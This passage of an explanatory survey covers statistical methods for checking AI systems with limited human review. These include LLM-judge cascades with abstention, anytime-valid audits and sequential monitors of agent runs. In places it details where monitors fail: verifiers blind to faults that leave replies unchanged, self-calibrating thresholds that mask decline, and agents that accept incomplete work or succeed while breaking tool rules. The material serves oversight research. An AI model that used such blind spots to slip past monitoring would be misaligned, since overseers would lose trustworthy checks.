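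The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the correction, much like the control variates in AI-assisted financial audits. With the judge that is right 80% of the time and a true fault rate of 10%, setting λ = 1 makes the estimate so noisy that the company would need nearly twice as many human labels as it would without AI. The best weight is about 0.28, which gives an estimate of 8.4% here and requires 17% fewer labels than using reviewers alone.

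That is a small benefit from a judge that is right 80% of the time. The benefit depends on how well the judge's ratings predict the human labels, which *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) measures by R², the squared correlation between the two. The number of human reviews can never fall below 1 − R² times the number needed without AI. If a study would need 200 reviews without AI and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 AI ratings reduce the requirement to 65, and more ratings could never reduce it below 60. The 80% judge has an R² of only 0.17 when 10% of replies are faulty, so the company would still need 167 reviews even if the judge graded all 10,000 replies.

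Kim objects to a common practice in which developers compare an AI judge with experts on a small sample, find good agreement, and then drop the experts. The example supports the objection, because 80% agreement is far less useful than it sounds. However, Kim's formula needs a value for R², which usually comes from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates R², the main study will be too small.

### Choosing replies while the labels come in

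Prediction-powered inference in this basic form labels replies at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the AI reports influence which items get a human label. It estimates the average human label with a confidence sequence, so the company can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Each item has a known chance of a human check, never below a fixed minimum, and the method gives more weight to labels that were less likely to be collected. The intervals remain valid no matter how biased the AI judges are.

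The best probability of checking an item is proportional to the standard deviation of its human label, given everything the company knows about the item beforehand. The method estimates this standard deviation from earlier checks, and doesn't use the judges' own uncertainty or disagreements. Judges may disagree about a reply even though every reviewer would call it clean and a human label would add little. With the 80% judge and a 10% fault rate, this rule checks flagged replies about 2.8 times as often as passed ones. Combined with the AI correction, it would need about a third fewer labels than human review of a purely random sample.

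Gao and colleagues tested the method on three real datasets. One was Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two AI models' answers. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. The competing method also used adaptive labelling, so the reduction relative to random labelling was presumably larger.

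The same kind of sampling can set a threshold. In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) give the example of a provider that scores each AI response for harm with a safety classifier and withholds responses that score above a cut-off. Their method starts with the most cautious cut-off and relaxes it as labels accumulate. With 95% probability, the expected rate of harm stays within the provider's limit at every cut-off used. The provider can label only some of the responses, such as 30% on average, and again the best probability of labelling a response rises with the standard deviation of the outcome. If the predictor of harm is poor, the method relaxes the cut-off more slowly, but the guarantee still holds.

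Xu and colleagues tested their method in a simulation and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the same number of labels, it reached less cautious settings than labelling everything or labelling at random. But they assume that new cases resemble old ones, so a model update would be a reason to start again from the cautious setting.

### Weak spots that an average hides

A batch can pass on average and still be bad for some customers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether any group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases has an accuracy below a chosen threshold. The auditor can choose each group to sample based on all earlier results, and can stop at any time.

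Zhou and colleagues set up two null hypotheses, each with its own e-process. The model's null is that no failing group exists. If the auditor keeps finding more errors than the threshold allows, the first e-process grows, and when it reaches 20 the auditor can declare a failure with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within a set budget of cases. If the groups the auditor picks after spending that budget keep doing well, the second e-process grows and the system passes the audit. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the budget is spent.

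One of their experiments used an AI pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of fact. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the best version of the test usually needed fewer labels to detect the failure in those categories than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

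An audit can be very short if the auditor knows where the failure is. Suppose an auditor samples only the category with 58% accuracy and bets on that accuracy. Each wrong answer multiplies the e-process by 0.42/0.17, or 2.47, and each right one by 0.58/0.83, or 0.70. The e-process reaches 20 after about 20 answers on average. In separate simulations, the quickest audits took 15 to 25 observations, but the auditor had been told where the failure was, while other auditors first had to find it.

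Passing an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans frequently passed systems that had a failing group, because they sampled too little from that group. A company that wanted a pass could therefore hire a weak auditor. A pass is evidence that the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failing group eventually, and even then only as the budget grows.

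### One budget for many tasks

Most companies have several AI systems to check and one team of reviewers. Ye and colleagues divide a single budget of human labels among many tasks so as to minimise the total squared error of the estimates, weighted by importance. The ideal number of labels for each task is proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per label).

Difficulty here means the variance left in the human labels after the best prediction-powered correction. If refund replies are four times as difficult as delivery replies, they should get twice as many labels. If an error in the refund estimate also matters four times as much, refund replies should get four times as many labels as delivery replies.

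The difficulties are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them from the labels as they arrive. It assumes that a task with few labels has a difficulty near the top of its plausible range. Otherwise it could neglect a hard task that looked easy at first, as the greedy tax audits neglected the florists. Ye and colleagues prove that the average loss from not knowing the difficulties in advance shrinks quickly as the budget grows. Their guarantee covers how well the method divides the labels among tasks, but doesn't by itself provide valid confidence intervals for the individual tasks.

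In synthetic tests, the method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%. The hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, but the ideal number of labels grows only with the square root of difficulty. The hardest question should therefore get about three times as many labels as the easiest, so an equal division was close to optimal. A company whose tasks are equally important and cost the same to check probably won't gain much from the method. In scenarios Ye and colleagues built where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, the method reduced the error by up to 40%.

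| Method | Question | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | What is the average human label? | Every interval in the series contains it, with a stated probability | About 870 labels instead of 1,100 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Does the system fail for any sizeable group? | A limited chance of a false alarm, however the auditor samples | Conclusions from as few as 20 observations |
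| Ye and colleagues | How should many tasks share one budget? | Close to the ideal division when the budget is large | Up to 22.7% fewer labels in synthetic tests, 4.5% on a real survey |

### What a passed batch can still contain

If the company runs SCALE and concludes that the fault rate is 10%, about 1,000 of the day's 10,000 replies are still faulty, and the test doesn't identify them. Like the SPRT, SCALE compares only two rates, so if the true rate is 15%, the test can reach either conclusion, and neither error probability applies.

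All of these methods treat human labels as correct, although reviewers make mistakes too. If reviewers missed half of all faults, a batch with 20% faults would appear to have 10%, and a test based on their labels would pass it about 99% of the time. Ye and colleagues allow for reviewers who vary from one judgement to the next, and average several labels for each task. Averaging reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of errors that all the reviewers share.

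## Language-model judges that pass uncertain cases on

SCALE uses an AI judge's reports to reach one verdict on a whole batch. Companies often also want to rely on the judge's individual verdicts, and must decide which to trust. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a statistical guarantee for that decision. Its judges compare two AI answers to the same question and pick the better one. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence falls below a threshold, the comparison passes to a stronger, more expensive model. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, and a person could take over.

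Several groups have since built on this work by changing how judges measure confidence, letting judges search the web when their confidence is low, and testing whether such guarantees hold on new kinds of data.

### Simulated annotators

The obvious measure of a judge's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict. When GPT-4-turbo compared chatbot answers from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, this probability differed from the model's rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high.

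Jung and colleagues instead have the model imitate five human annotators. For each one, they put five of that person's past choices into the prompt and ask which answer that person would prefer. They then average the model's five probabilities. If the probabilities for the first answer are 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 35%, the judge picks the first answer with 75% confidence.

This reduced the average gap to 9.5 points for GPT-4 and from 37 to 7.5 points for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Imitating particular people may explain only part of the improvement, since GPT-4's gap was just 11.3 points even when the researchers gave the examples random labels.

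### Setting the threshold

Suppose the customer-service company wants to know whether an updated model writes better replies, and has 10,000 pairs of old and new replies to compare. People first compare 500 other pairs as a calibration set. The company wants the AI verdicts it accepts to disagree with people at most 10% of the time, and allows a 10% chance that its threshold results in more disagreement than that.

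With a threshold of 0.90, the company would accept the judge's verdict on 200 of the 500 pairs. The judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 8.8%, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer disagreements would be 10%. So 8.8% is the upper confidence bound, and the company may use this threshold because the bound is below 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Within 10%? |
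|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 250 | 20 | 8% | 10.7% | No |

Jung and colleagues test the strictest threshold first and lower it until one fails. Each test reuses the same calibration set, whereas the SPRT examines new items one by one. Here the company would stop when 0.85 fails and use 0.90.

When Jung and colleagues skipped the bound and used the lowest threshold with an observed rate under 10%, only 47.5% of runs with GPT-4 on summaries kept to the limit. That is roughly what one would expect, because the observed rate at the chosen threshold is close to the limit, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

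### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that breaks the limit. If the company ran 20 independent tests on such thresholds, the chance that at least one would pass could be up to 88%. Real tests share calibration cases, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) divides the allowed chance of error by the number of candidate thresholds. With 50 candidates, each test is allowed a 0.2% chance of error instead of 10%. The upper bound on the disagreement rate, given 12 disagreements in 200 cases, then rises from 8.8% to 12.5%, and the threshold fails. The method controlled the error rate on question-answering tests with seven language models. But the algorithm printed in the paper leaves out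 the division, so a team that copied it would lose the proven guarantee.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. The company ends up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%, however many come after it. But the company must fix the order before seeing the labels and stop at the first failure. The first threshold must also accept at least 22 pairs, because with fewer, the bound can't fall below 10% even if there are no disagreements.

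With three judges in a row, each gets a third of the 10%. The company calibrates the second judge only on pairs that the first passes to it, and the third only on pairs that the second passes on. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if each judge's rate does.

### Agreement, coverage and cost

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in that order. They repeated each test over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets, and allowed a 10% chance of missing the target.

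| Dataset | GPT-4 agreement when judging everything | Target agreement | Coverage | Verdicts from the two cheaper models | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 76% | 90% | 55.7% | 56.5% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 78% | 85% | 63.2% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers, ties allowed) | 63% | 80% | 42.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

The reported costs cover only ChatArena and count only payments to OpenAI. With a target of 80%, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison, and gave verdicts on 77.6% of them. With a target of 85%, the cheapest version cost 65.5% as much and gave verdicts on 60.9%. Each verdict then cost slightly more than one from GPT-4 alone, because the total includes the comparisons that none of the three models settled. Using five simulated annotators raised the cost to 2.85 times that of a single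 GPT-4 call per comparison.

At 63% coverage, about 3,700 of the company's 10,000 comparisons would still need a person, or more than 18 days of its reviewers' time. The threshold doesn't depend on how many reviewers are available. The comparisons the cascade passes on are also harder for people. In a separate check on 600 ChatArena examples, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer when the cascade gave a verdict, and 82% when it didn't. A single reviewer's answer on these comparisons may therefore be less reliable than the company hopes.

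Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, later tested newer judges (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B) with a target of 85%, and the results were less reassuring. Simulated annotators met the target in about 90% of runs on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but in only 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A confidence measure trained for each dataset raised the HH-RLHF figure only to 51.6%.

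Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to the assumption that disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument for testing in a fixed order, which doesn't need that assumption. If disagreement rises and falls unpredictably, the procedure should stop too early and lose coverage but still stay within its limit. Noise in the test sets may explain some of the failures, but the cause remains unclear.

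### From Chow's rule to risk-coverage curves

Chow's rule requires knowing the costs of an error and a review. A company that cannot estimate those costs can instead try every threshold and plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate among accepted cases against coverage, the share of cases accepted. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks and added a guaranteed limit on the error rate, with a correction for trying many thresholds. Jung and colleagues replaced that correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order.

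Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, report such curves for AI judges. Their confidence measure is cheaper than simulated annotators. The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the method averages the two probabilities. If a judge gives the same answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, and the verdict counts as doubtful. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, this ranked right verdicts above wrong ones more reliably than simulated annotators did. Coverage on MT-Bench was:

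| Permitted error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share of cases that any system must withhold. If the system's error rate on all cases is μ and the error limit is α, it must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them, even with perfect confidence scores. Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 23% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so a 10% limit requires it to withhold about 15%. It withheld 46%, mostly because its confidence scores do not cleanly separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

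SCOPE's rule for choosing a threshold is more lenient than the one above. Each accepted error adds 0.9 to a total, each accepted correct verdict subtracts 0.1, and the total must be −1 or lower. The threshold of 0.85, which failed the earlier rule with 20 disagreements in 250, would pass this one with a total of −5. Badshah and colleagues guarantee only that the error rate stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so an individual company could exceed it.

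Even that promise seems too strong. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its confidence scores are useless. There is a 28% chance that its ten highest-scoring calibration verdicts will all be right, which would satisfy the rule, yet each verdict the company then accepts would still have a 12% chance of being wrong. Average error rates did stay just under 10% in the MT-Bench tests, but that doesn't guarantee the same result for other judges and datasets.

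Other successors change what happens when a judge is unsure. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges, because a single judge's confidence is often unreliable. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge of factual answers search the web and try again when it is unsure. With a 20% error limit, one judge settled about 45% of trivia questions without searching. The proof covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the main method searches many pairs for the highest coverage, so they also report a version that corrects for this search. They intend cases that remain doubtful to go to human review, which the study did not include.

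### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain instead of applying a threshold afterwards. One method, TruthRL, scores a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training teaches a model when to abstain. They compared the two approaches at the same coverage, since a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

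At a fixed coverage, a model can lower its error rate by answering more questions correctly or by withholding more of its wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and must withhold 300 answers. If 240 of the withheld answers are wrong, 160 errors remain among the other 700, or 22.9%. If training also corrects 35 more of those 700 answers than it makes wrong, 125 errors remain, or 17.9%.

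Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model had answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained incorrectly. Abstaining whenever the original model's confidence fell below a threshold did just as well, at 84.6%, when confidence was measured by how consistent in meaning its repeated answers were, but reached only 59.5% when it was measured by the model's raw probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about five points.

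The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. At matched coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The margin is small, but this approach also lets a company change the coverage without retraining. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less useful, so a company should refit the confidence measure and recalibrate the threshold after each update.

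### What average agreement leaves out

The guarantee covers the average error rate over all accepted cases, so the rate for one type of case can exceed the limit. Suppose the company accepts 1,000 verdicts and 60 are wrong, a 6% error rate that is within its 10% limit. If 100 of the verdicts concern refunds and 40 of those are wrong, the error rate is 40% for refunds and 2.2% for everything else.

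The company could calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes as giving per-group guarantees. But each group then needs its own labelled cases. A group with only 15 calibration cases could never pass the test above, even if the judge got all of them right. Separate thresholds also help only with groups that someone has thought to define.

A verdict can also match people's preferences and still be wrong. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One chatbot replies "A great electrical engineer", and the other gives a longer answer that calls Tesla "she" throughout. All the annotators preferred the longer answer. Mistral-7B chose it too, with enough confidence for the cascade to accept its verdict.

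People may also disagree with each other. When several people had labelled a comparison, Jung and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with the majority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studied code summaries and descriptions of code changes, and found that pooling labels this way often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. A judge can agree with 90% of majority verdicts while many individual reviewers would object to far more than 10% of its choices.

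### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this condition by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and evaluating on answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though at a target of 85% its coverage fell from 63% to 55%.

Kotte tested larger changes on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. When calibration and test cases came from different parts of the same dataset, ordered by date or source, a fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 15 of 25 settings. When they came from different datasets, it exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16. The second test was severe because the models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. By Kotte's formula, the models would have had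 to withhold at least a third of their answers to meet the limit, and 82% in the worst case. But a company that relied on the old threshold would have had no warning that the error rate had risen.

Adjusting the threshold after each answer reduced the failures under the milder change from 15 settings to one. It still failed in 14 of 16 tests when the change was between datasets. A stricter monitor, which released answers only while it had enough evidence that the error rate was within the limit, had no failures in the same 16 tests. But it needed to learn the truth about every case, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that a system that learns the truth only about the answers it releases cannot guarantee the limit under every possible change unless it never answers.

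A company that reviews only the cases its judge passes on to people has no human labels for the verdicts it accepts from the judge. Reviewing a minimum number of those verdicts, chosen at random, would partly fill this gap. If people check 50 accepted verdicts a day and the rate at which they disagree with the judge rises from 6% to 20%, they will find about ten disagreements a day instead of three.

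## Monitoring an AI agent step by step

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, running code or issuing a payment. A judge that grades only the finished answer catches mistakes too late, because a mistake at step three can waste every later step or send a payment that is hard to recover. Developers therefore often add a verifier, a second model that scores the run after each step, usually by estimating the probability that the run will succeed. Someone must still decide how low the score has to fall before a person steps in. Repeated checks cause false alarms, as they do with the dashboard that a manager checks every morning, because a good run of 50 steps has 50 chances to score too low.

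*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) turns any verifier's scores into a sequential test. The test limits the false alarm rate, meaning the probability of flagging, at any step, a run that would have succeeded.

### Testing whether a run will succeed

The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct output, and the alternative is that it won't. After step t, the test statistic is the density ratio

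M_t = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far),

where p₀ measures how probable those scores are in unsuccessful runs and p₁ how probable they are in successful ones. This is Wald's likelihood ratio, but for the whole sequence of scores at once, because scores within a run depend on each other. If anyone knew both distributions exactly, M would be an e-process, and flagging a run when M reached 20 would keep the false alarm rate within 5%.

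Nobody does, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs whose results they know. For each step, they train a simple classifier to predict, from the scores so far, the probability g that the run will succeed. By Bayes' rule,

M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after four steps the classifier gives this one a 20% chance. Then M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6, so these scores are six times as probable in a run that will fail. If a better fifth score raises the chance to 60%, M falls back to 1, which is no evidence either way.

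### The threshold

Because M is only an estimate, it may cross 20 too often in successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using the successful runs in one half of the calibration set, after training the classifiers on the other half. For each of those successful runs, they record the highest value M reached, since the test flags a run if M exceeds the threshold even once.

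Suppose there are 200 such runs. The company allows a 5% false alarm rate (α) and a 5% chance (δ) that an unlucky calibration set leads to a higher rate. The threshold is then the fifth-highest of the 200 peaks. Using the tenth-highest, which corresponds to 5% of the runs, would push the false alarm rate above 5% for about half of all calibration sets.

The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. With α and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59 runs, as in the ballot comparison audit. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest peak among those runs. With fewer, the method never flags anything.

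Those 59 runs are only the successful ones in one half of the calibration set, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs about 236 labelled runs. The two allowances add up, so the overall chance of flagging a good run could be nearly 10%. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues gave nine-tenths of the target to α and one-tenth to δ. For an overall limit of 5%, that split raises the minimum from 59 to 116 successful runs. As with the AI judges' thresholds, a new version of the agent or the verifier requires a new calibration set.

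### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents, with older models than companies use today:

| Agent | Datasets | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aviary, which calls tools | GSM8k (school maths), HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| OctoTools, which calls tools | MedQA (medical exams) | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning in steps | MATH and AIME (competition maths), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | A model trained to grade reasoning steps |

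The verifiers were weak. They scored a successful run above an unsuccessful one with a probability between 0.59 and 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5.

Two of the four baselines flagged a run when the verifier's score fell below α, one using raw scores and the other using scores recalibrated to match actual success rates. The third applied E-valuator's threshold procedure to the raw scores instead of the density ratio. The fourth treated the estimated ratio as exact and applied a randomised version of Ville's threshold to it.

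E-valuator stayed within the false alarm limit on all six datasets. Among the methods that did so, it had the highest power, meaning the share of unsuccessful runs it flagged, or tied for it. These are the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, which is far more lenient than most companies would accept:

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Same threshold procedure on raw scores | 12% | 36% |
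| Randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |

Even perfectly calibrated scores don't limit false alarms. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the rest have a 50% chance, and each run's score equals its chance. Of 100,000 runs, 995 succeed, and a rule that flags only runs scoring below 1% flags 495 of those successful runs.

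Stopping flagged runs early also saves computation. Sadhuka and colleagues report keeping up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) on one dataset. In the result they describe in most detail, on MATH, the agent used 84% of the tokens and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. This is only slightly better than skipping 16% of the questions at random, which would keep 84% of the accuracy for about the same number of tokens. The baselines that used only verifier scores did worse than random skipping, needing over 98% of the tokens for comparable accuracy.

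In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a better trade-off when monitoring a coding agent on real software bugs. Their monitor learns combinations of simple signs, such as tool errors and repeated failed actions, and accumulates evidence by betting on how often they appear. It stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. But with only 22 successful runs, the actual false alarm rate could be between about 3% and 35%.

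An outside comparison, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to E-valuator. It found that a single calibrated threshold on the raw score was competitive on maths problems and harmful conversations, and raised the alarm earlier. This conflicts with the HotpotQA result, where thresholding raw scores caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. The verifiers may explain the difference, since combining scores helps less if one low score from a good verifier is already strong evidence. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' maths tests, with a 30% false alarm limit, a dedicated verifier gave over 90% power, while the model's own token probabilities gave about 50%. That gap is larger than the differences between most of the monitors.

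### Flags, misses and reviewers

A test with a 5% false alarm rate can still miss many bad runs. Suppose the customer-service company has an agent that handles refunds from start to finish and completes 1,000 runs a day, 100 of them bad. If the test has 60% power, it will flag about 45 of the 900 good runs and miss about 40 of the bad ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
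| Bad runs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All runs | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The test misses 40 bad runs, and 57% of its flags are correct. Following a whole run takes longer than reading a reply, so suppose the reviewers can check 50 a day. If they pick 50 of the 105 flagged runs at random, they find about 29 bad ones. The other 71 bad runs get through, of which 31 were flagged but not reviewed and 40 were never flagged. The company could lower α to get fewer flags, but it would then miss more bad runs.

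With 200 reviews a day, the reviewers could check every flag and use the other 95 reviews on random unflagged runs. They would find only about four bad runs among those 95, but the company could use that count to estimate roughly how many it was missing.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how good the agent is. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were bad, the test would flag about 50 good runs and 6 bad ones, so only 11% of flags would be right. Reviewers would find the flags less useful as the agent improved, even though the false alarm rate stayed the same.

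A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still miss many failures. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of AI agents working in teams, the agents responsible for verification rejected 6.6% of valid work but accepted 49.4% of incomplete work. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used successful runs to set its monitor's threshold, with a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. On average, the monitor caught 93% of failures on one of four benchmarks but only 56% on another.

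### When the verifier is wrong

If the verifier's scores carried no information, E-valuator would still stay within its false alarm limit. It would flag about 5% of good runs and 5% of bad ones, or 45 and 5 in the refund example. Reviewers would do just as well picking 50 runs at random, but they couldn't detect the problem from the false alarm rate alone.

A verifier can also flag many faulty runs without detecting the faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the original, faultless runs just as often because the replies were the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100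 clean runs.

The labels used to calibrate E-valuator matter too, because a run can reach the right result by breaking rules. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs on retail tasks against five rules for using tools and found violations in 21. A company that calibrated on final results alone would count such runs as good.

Some monitors keep adjusting their threshold so that the alarm rate stays on target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this can hide a slow decline, because the threshold moves with the decline and keeps the alarm rate at 5%. With a fixed threshold, a decline that lowered the verifier's scores would produce more flags.

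### Limiting misses instead

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives two reasons for limiting only false alarms. A monitor that raises many false alarms is impractical, and nobody can guarantee detection without data on failures or assumptions about them.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that a company with enough failed runs can swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, and the statistic is 1/M, which grows with evidence of success. The company sets the threshold using the highest value that 1/M reached in each failed run. It clears any run that crosses the threshold and sends a run that ends without crossing to a reviewer. With a 5% limit, the test clears at most 5% of failed runs, apart from the allowance for an unlucky calibration set.

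The main drawback is more false alarms. Suppose the evidence for good and bad runs follows two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a threshold flagging 5% of good runs catches 60% of bad ones. Catching 95% of bad runs would then mean flagging 40% of good ones. In the refund example, reviewers who can check 50 runs a day would receive 455 flags, 360 for good runs and 95 for bad ones. Only 21% of the flagged runs would be bad.

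Calibration also takes longer, because the 59 runs must now be failures. If 10% of runs fail, the company needs about 1,180 labelled runs, compared with about 130 for the original test. The swapped test also cannot stop a bad run early, because it identifies one only at the end, by the lack of evidence.

Schirmer and colleagues avoid this delay by calibrating an ordinary score threshold on unsafe outputs, so the alarm can still go off partway through. Their monitor kept misses within the chosen limit on maths problems, but strict limits again led to many false alarms.

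### Withholding an output until the evidence is strong enough

A test that waits for evidence of success suits work that the company can hold back. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, built one for systems that write an answer, score it and revise it. Their release wrapper, which they published in May 2026, starts from the null hypothesis that the system cannot solve the task at all. It works like this:

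1. Before deployment, the developers collect wrong answers that nevertheless scored well. The scores of these answers form the reference pool.
2. The wrapper compares each new answer's score with the pool. The p-value is (1 + the number of pool scores at least as high) / (1 + the size of the pool).
3. A running total starts at 1. A small p-value multiplies it by more than 1, and a large one by less.
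4. If the total reaches 1/α, the wrapper releases the current answer. If it doesn't within a set number of attempts, the wrapper releases nothing.

Cho and Sun tested this on Python problems, giving a 7-billion-parameter coding model ten attempts at each. Each program's score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct. The pool held the scores of 170 wrong programs, 24 of which had passed every visible test. Even a perfect score therefore has a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146, and multiplies the total by only about 1.56. At α = 10%, the total must reach 10, which takes six perfect scores in a row.

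They counted a problem as unsolvable if none of the ten attempts was correct. This left 30 unsolvable problems and 148 solvable ones:

| Release rule | Unsolvable problems released | Solvable problems released | Wrong programs among those | Average attempt at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper, α = 10% | 0 of 30 | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| One p-value of 20% or less | 2 of 30 | 99% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
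| High and stable score | 7 of 30 | 93% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| Model confident in its text | 23 of 30 | 78% | 12.1% | 2.0 |

If people took over everything the wrapper withheld, they would get 64 of the 178 problems, including 34 that the model had solved at some point. The simpler rule in the second row would send them only 29 problems but release six wrong programs. The wrapper requires about six extra reviews for each wrong program it stops, which is worthwhile for code that handles payments but perhaps not for routine scripts.

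The guarantee is that the wrapper releases an answer to an unsolvable task with probability at most α. It doesn't limit wrong answers to solvable tasks. It also assumes that a high score on any attempt at an unsolvable task is no more likely than in the pool, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A model that keeps making the same mistake breaks this assumption.

In one of Cho and Sun's examples, a pattern-matching problem, all ten programs were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. That score has a p-value of 0.216, so under the assumption about one attempt in five should score that high, yet all ten did. The total had grown to 5.5 when the attempts ran out. At the same growth rate, it would have passed 10 on the fourteenth attempt, and the wrapper would have released a wrong program. A company using such a wrapper should therefore keep the number of attempts low or stop counting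 a repeated mistake as new evidence.

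## Sending questions to a queue of human experts

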